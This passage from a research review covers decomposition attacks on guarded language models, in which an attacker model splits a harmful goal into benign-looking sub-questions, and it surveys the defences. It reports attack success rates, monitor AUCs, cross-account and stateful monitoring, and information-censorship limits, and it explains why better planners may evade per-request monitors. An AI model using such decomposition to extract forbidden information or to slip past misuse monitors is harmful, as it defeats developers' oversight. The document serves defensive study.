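Developers can test a guarded model against the strongest attacker they can build and monitor live traffic for requests that add up to something harmful. Many published tests use fairly weak decomposers, so they probably understate the risk. There is little evidence on whether monitors would catch a better planner.

### What a test with a weak attacker can show

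A decomposition test measures the attacker as well as the guarded model. The success rate it finds is a minimum for attackers of that strength, and a better attacker might succeed much more often. On BSD, the success rate against GPT-5 rose from 45% with the 7-billion-parameter attacker to 78% with a 72-billion-parameter one, so a developer that ran only the weaker test would have understated the risk by 33 percentage points.

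Jones and colleagues call their results a lower bound because their attackers followed simple, fixed procedures. The researchers expect more misuse from a weak model that works as an agent and queries the target repeatedly, or one trained with reinforcement learning to exploit a particular target.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) have since tried an agent of this kind in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard CyBench tasks alone, but it solved 37–40% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that didn't know the full task. The supporting software also differed between the two cases, so GPT-5.2's help may not account for all of the gain.

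A report on a decomposition test should name the attacker model, describe its training and give the number of questions it could ask. Brown and colleagues do this for BSD, and the number of questions mattered in their attacks on GPT-4.1. The report should also include the attacker's score without the target so that readers can work out the uplift.

Test results also depend on how the sub-questions are presented. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine guarded models using the same expert-written plans for two harmful goals in each condition. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the steps were in a single prompt, 26% when they were in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. A developer that tests only within one conversation could therefore miss many successful attacks, although separating the steps made no meaningful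 difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Expert-written plans avoid relying on a weak decomposer, but an expert has to write a new one for every goal, and two goals are too few to generalise from. The scoring was also lenient, since an attack counted as a success once it produced half the components on a checklist.

### Why tests go out of date

Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is available, because every new model creates new combinations. Their programming experiment paired three guarded models with five open-weight attackers, for a total of 15 pairs. A sixth attacker would add three more, and one of those might succeed where all the earlier pairs had failed, even if the guarded models stayed the same.

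Even a test with the strongest available attacker could soon be out of date, because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Brown and colleagues note that developers often have versions of their strongest models without refusal training. A developer could use one of these to stand in for near-future open-weight attackers. To measure uplift, the developer would need tasks that this stronger attacker couldn't do alone.

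### Judging one request at a time

Researchers often score detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose the organisers of the film quiz use a detector to score four questions for suspicion. Two come from players trying to get the prize answer and score 0.8 and 0.4. Two come from ordinary film fans and score 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each player's question with each fan's gives four pairs. The detector scores the player's question higher in three of them and lower in one (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUC is 0.75.

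Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on sub-questions. They then retrained it on a fifth of the prompts, so it had seen examples of the attack it would face. This raised its AUC to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on sub-questions.

These figures may somewhat understate how well the detector would perform on ordinary traffic. The unsafe sub-questions came from BSD and the safe ones from WMDP, which also covers hazardous subjects, so the detector had to tell sensitive questions from slightly more sensitive ones. Most real users ask neither kind. But the attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the sub-questions, and the retrained detector had been trained on sub-questions from that same attacker. A decomposer that is better, or just unfamiliar, might be harder to detect.

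### Judging a user's requests together

Stateful monitors have more evidence because they can consider a user's prompts together. Brown and colleagues built one that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history of 10 to 400 and asks a language model whether together they suggest misuse. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's ability to reason over many prompts at once.

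False alarms were still a serious problem when only a small share of an attacker's requests were harmful. AUC doesn't capture this problem because it doesn't depend on how common harmful items are. The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100 attackers, and its monitor catches 85% of the attackers while flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 85 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of flagged users would be attackers.

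Isak and Dressman propose tracking what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests look. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. The monitor then records which of these components each session has produced and adds them to the user's running total. If $V$ is the set of components the user has obtained and $R_a$ is the set that attack $a$ requires, the monitor flags the user when, for any attack on its list,

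$$\frac{|V \cap R_a|}{|R_a|} \ge \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. In the film quiz, the list might contain Spielberg's birth year and the winner at the 1946 ceremony. Asking for the birth year ten times would count only once, and any number of questions about other films would count for nothing. An alarm also comes with an explanation, such as "two of two components". But the monitor can recognise only attacks that someone has already broken into components, and it assumes that each user has one account.

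### Monitoring agents as they work

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors flag an attack and whether they do so at the right time. Their benchmark includes 582 harmful tasks already split into sub-requests, a second version of these with benign requests mixed in, and benign tasks for comparison. Google's Gemma 4 model played the agent and simulated its tools.

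The researchers define a conversation's harm window as the span from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. For decomposition attacks, half of the windows were about ten messages or shorter. The table gives results for four monitors that used Gemma 4 as the judge. The last two columns show results with false alarms capped at 10% of benign conversations.

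| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The combined intent of all requests so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Even the monitor that saw one message at a time did far better than the detectors in Brown and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that it judged the agent's actions, and sending a phishing email is more clearly harmful than asking a biology question. The monitor could also flag an attack at every message, and the benign tasks may have been easier to tell apart from the harmful ones than WMDP questions are from BSD questions.

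Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on harmless preparatory steps. An early flag still stops an attack, so the last column is less worrying for security than it looks. But a monitor that reacts before there is much evidence will probably also interrupt legitimate work. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each alarm threshold on the same data they used for scoring. Choosing it on separate data lowered the Gemma results by about 12 points on average.

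Monitors also wrongly flagged refusals. The researchers made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent declined at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most models as judge, the monitors that focused on actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies.

The high detection rates don't show how well the monitors would do against a skilled attacker. Pramod and colleagues say their benchmark tests for unintentional breaches of a security policy, not for robustness against someone trying to avoid detection. The benchmark also puts every sub-request into a single conversation, which makes the monitor's job easier.

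### Pooling evidence across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. They tested this on simulated traffic containing attacks planned by gpt-oss-120b, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

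With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor caught 75%, with wrongful refusals in 2.7% of benign conversations. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with wrongful refusals in about 1.5% of benign conversations. At that ratio, 272 harmful conversations come with 27,200 benign ones, of which about 400 would include a wrongful refusal. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. The researchers report that its advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large.

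*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks without using any information about accounts. It represents each request as a point in a mathematical space, using a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together and benign requests further away. It blocks a request whose point is close enough to that of an earlier one. In tests, it blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful goals, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests.

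That false-alarm rate is per request, so the chance of a wrongful block grows with each request a person makes. At 0.2%, someone who made 100 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one, if the errors were independent. Blocking one piece also doesn't undo the answers that came before it. On a stricter version of the test, the first block came at the second or third piece on average, when the attacker already had one or two answers.

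TwinGate's results suggest that a monitor may not need to know who is asking. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that reliable protection with an acceptable burden on honest users depends on linking requests to one person, or on some other independent evidence or control. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers could introduce stricter identity or payment checks. These would make monitoring more effective, but users would lose some privacy.

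### Are better plans harder to detect?

Better plans are almost certainly harder to detect with monitors that check each request separately, because planning well includes writing innocuous sub-questions. Brown and colleagues found some evidence of this in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B as it read different prompts. Jailbreaks looked similar to questions that models refuse, while sub-questions looked more like benign ones. Splitting a question into more parts made the sub-questions look even more benign.

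Fewer alarms don't always mean a better plan, though. In the tests by Glukhov and colleagues, Llama set off fewer alarms than Mistral 7B but also gained less information.

It is less clear how better planning affects monitors that combine requests. A complete plan has to obtain everything the task requires, so a list of components like Isak and Dressman's should fill up even if each question looks ordinary. If anything, a plan with better coverage should fill it sooner.

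But a good planner may also leave less evidence, because an attacker who writes good sub-questions straight away needs fewer attempts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. TwinGate cut a persistent automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, partly because each failed attempt made later ones easier to recognise.

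Sun, Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether detection carries over to other planners. They trained TwinGate on attacks from two of three decomposers, then tested it only on attacks from the third. It did only slightly worse than the version trained on all three. This is encouraging, but all three decomposers were open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters and used the same attack software. The third also wasn't clearly a better planner than the other two. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked, so TwinGate's result doesn't come just from detecting bad plans.

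Brown and colleagues' two decomposers, one trained and one untrained, would allow a more direct test. Defenders could run the same monitor on the sub-questions each one writes for the same tasks and the same target. If the monitor missed more of the trained decomposer's attacks, the training would have made attacks harder to detect as well as more successful.

### Limiting what the answers can reveal

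Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't try to recognise attackers. They call it information censorship. The developer sets a limit on how much a fixed number of answers may reveal about a forbidden question, using their measure of leakage. For $k$ questions and a limit of $\varepsilon$, the requirement is

$$\sup_{p \in \Phi,\; q_1, \dots, q_k} \mathbb{E}[\text{leakage}] \le \varepsilon$$

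Here $p$ is what the attacker believes before asking anything, and $\Phi$ is the set of starting beliefs that the developer has allowed for. The expectation averages over the replies the model might give, and "sup" means the worst case over all beliefs in $\Phi$ and every set of $k$ questions. Only forbidden answers count, so an attacker who becomes confident of a wrong answer hasn't breached the limit.

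The guarantee covers the best possible questions, so it would hold however skilled the planner was, but it depends on what the attacker already knows. In the film quiz, the alphabetical list of winners helps only a player who already knows their dates. If $\Phi$ left such players out, the assistant might release the list to everyone. A new open-weight model with more knowledge could break the guarantee in the same way. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker asks at most $k$ questions, which a developer can enforce only by counting each person's questions.

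Checking every combination of questions soon becomes impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues show how to limit the leakage from each reply separately. If the replies are independent given what the attacker already believes, $k$ replies leak at most $k$ times the limit for one reply. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term for the dependence between replies.

One way to enforce the limit is to answer at random. The model gives its real reply with probability

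$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{L},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the limit for one reply and $L$ is the most that any single question could be expected to reveal without the defence.

Suppose the developer allows a total leakage of 0.5 nats over ten questions, or 0.05 nats per reply, and the most revealing question would leak 1 nat. The model could then answer only 5% of the time. If the same total had to cover twenty questions, the model could answer only 2.5% of the time.

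Honest users would face the same odds. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, wherever this method applies, the model's expected usefulness falls to $t$ times its normal level, or a twentieth in the example. A developer could apply the method only to sensitive subjects, but it would then need to recognise every question that might contribute to a forbidden answer, and the difficulty of doing so is why decomposition attacks are hard to detect.

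Other forms of information censorship might waste fewer answers, but they can't avoid the trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an honest user can learn under any method that meets the requirement for single replies. The limit is tightest when the user wants information close to what an attacker wants. A toxicologist could therefore lose much more than someone asking about films.
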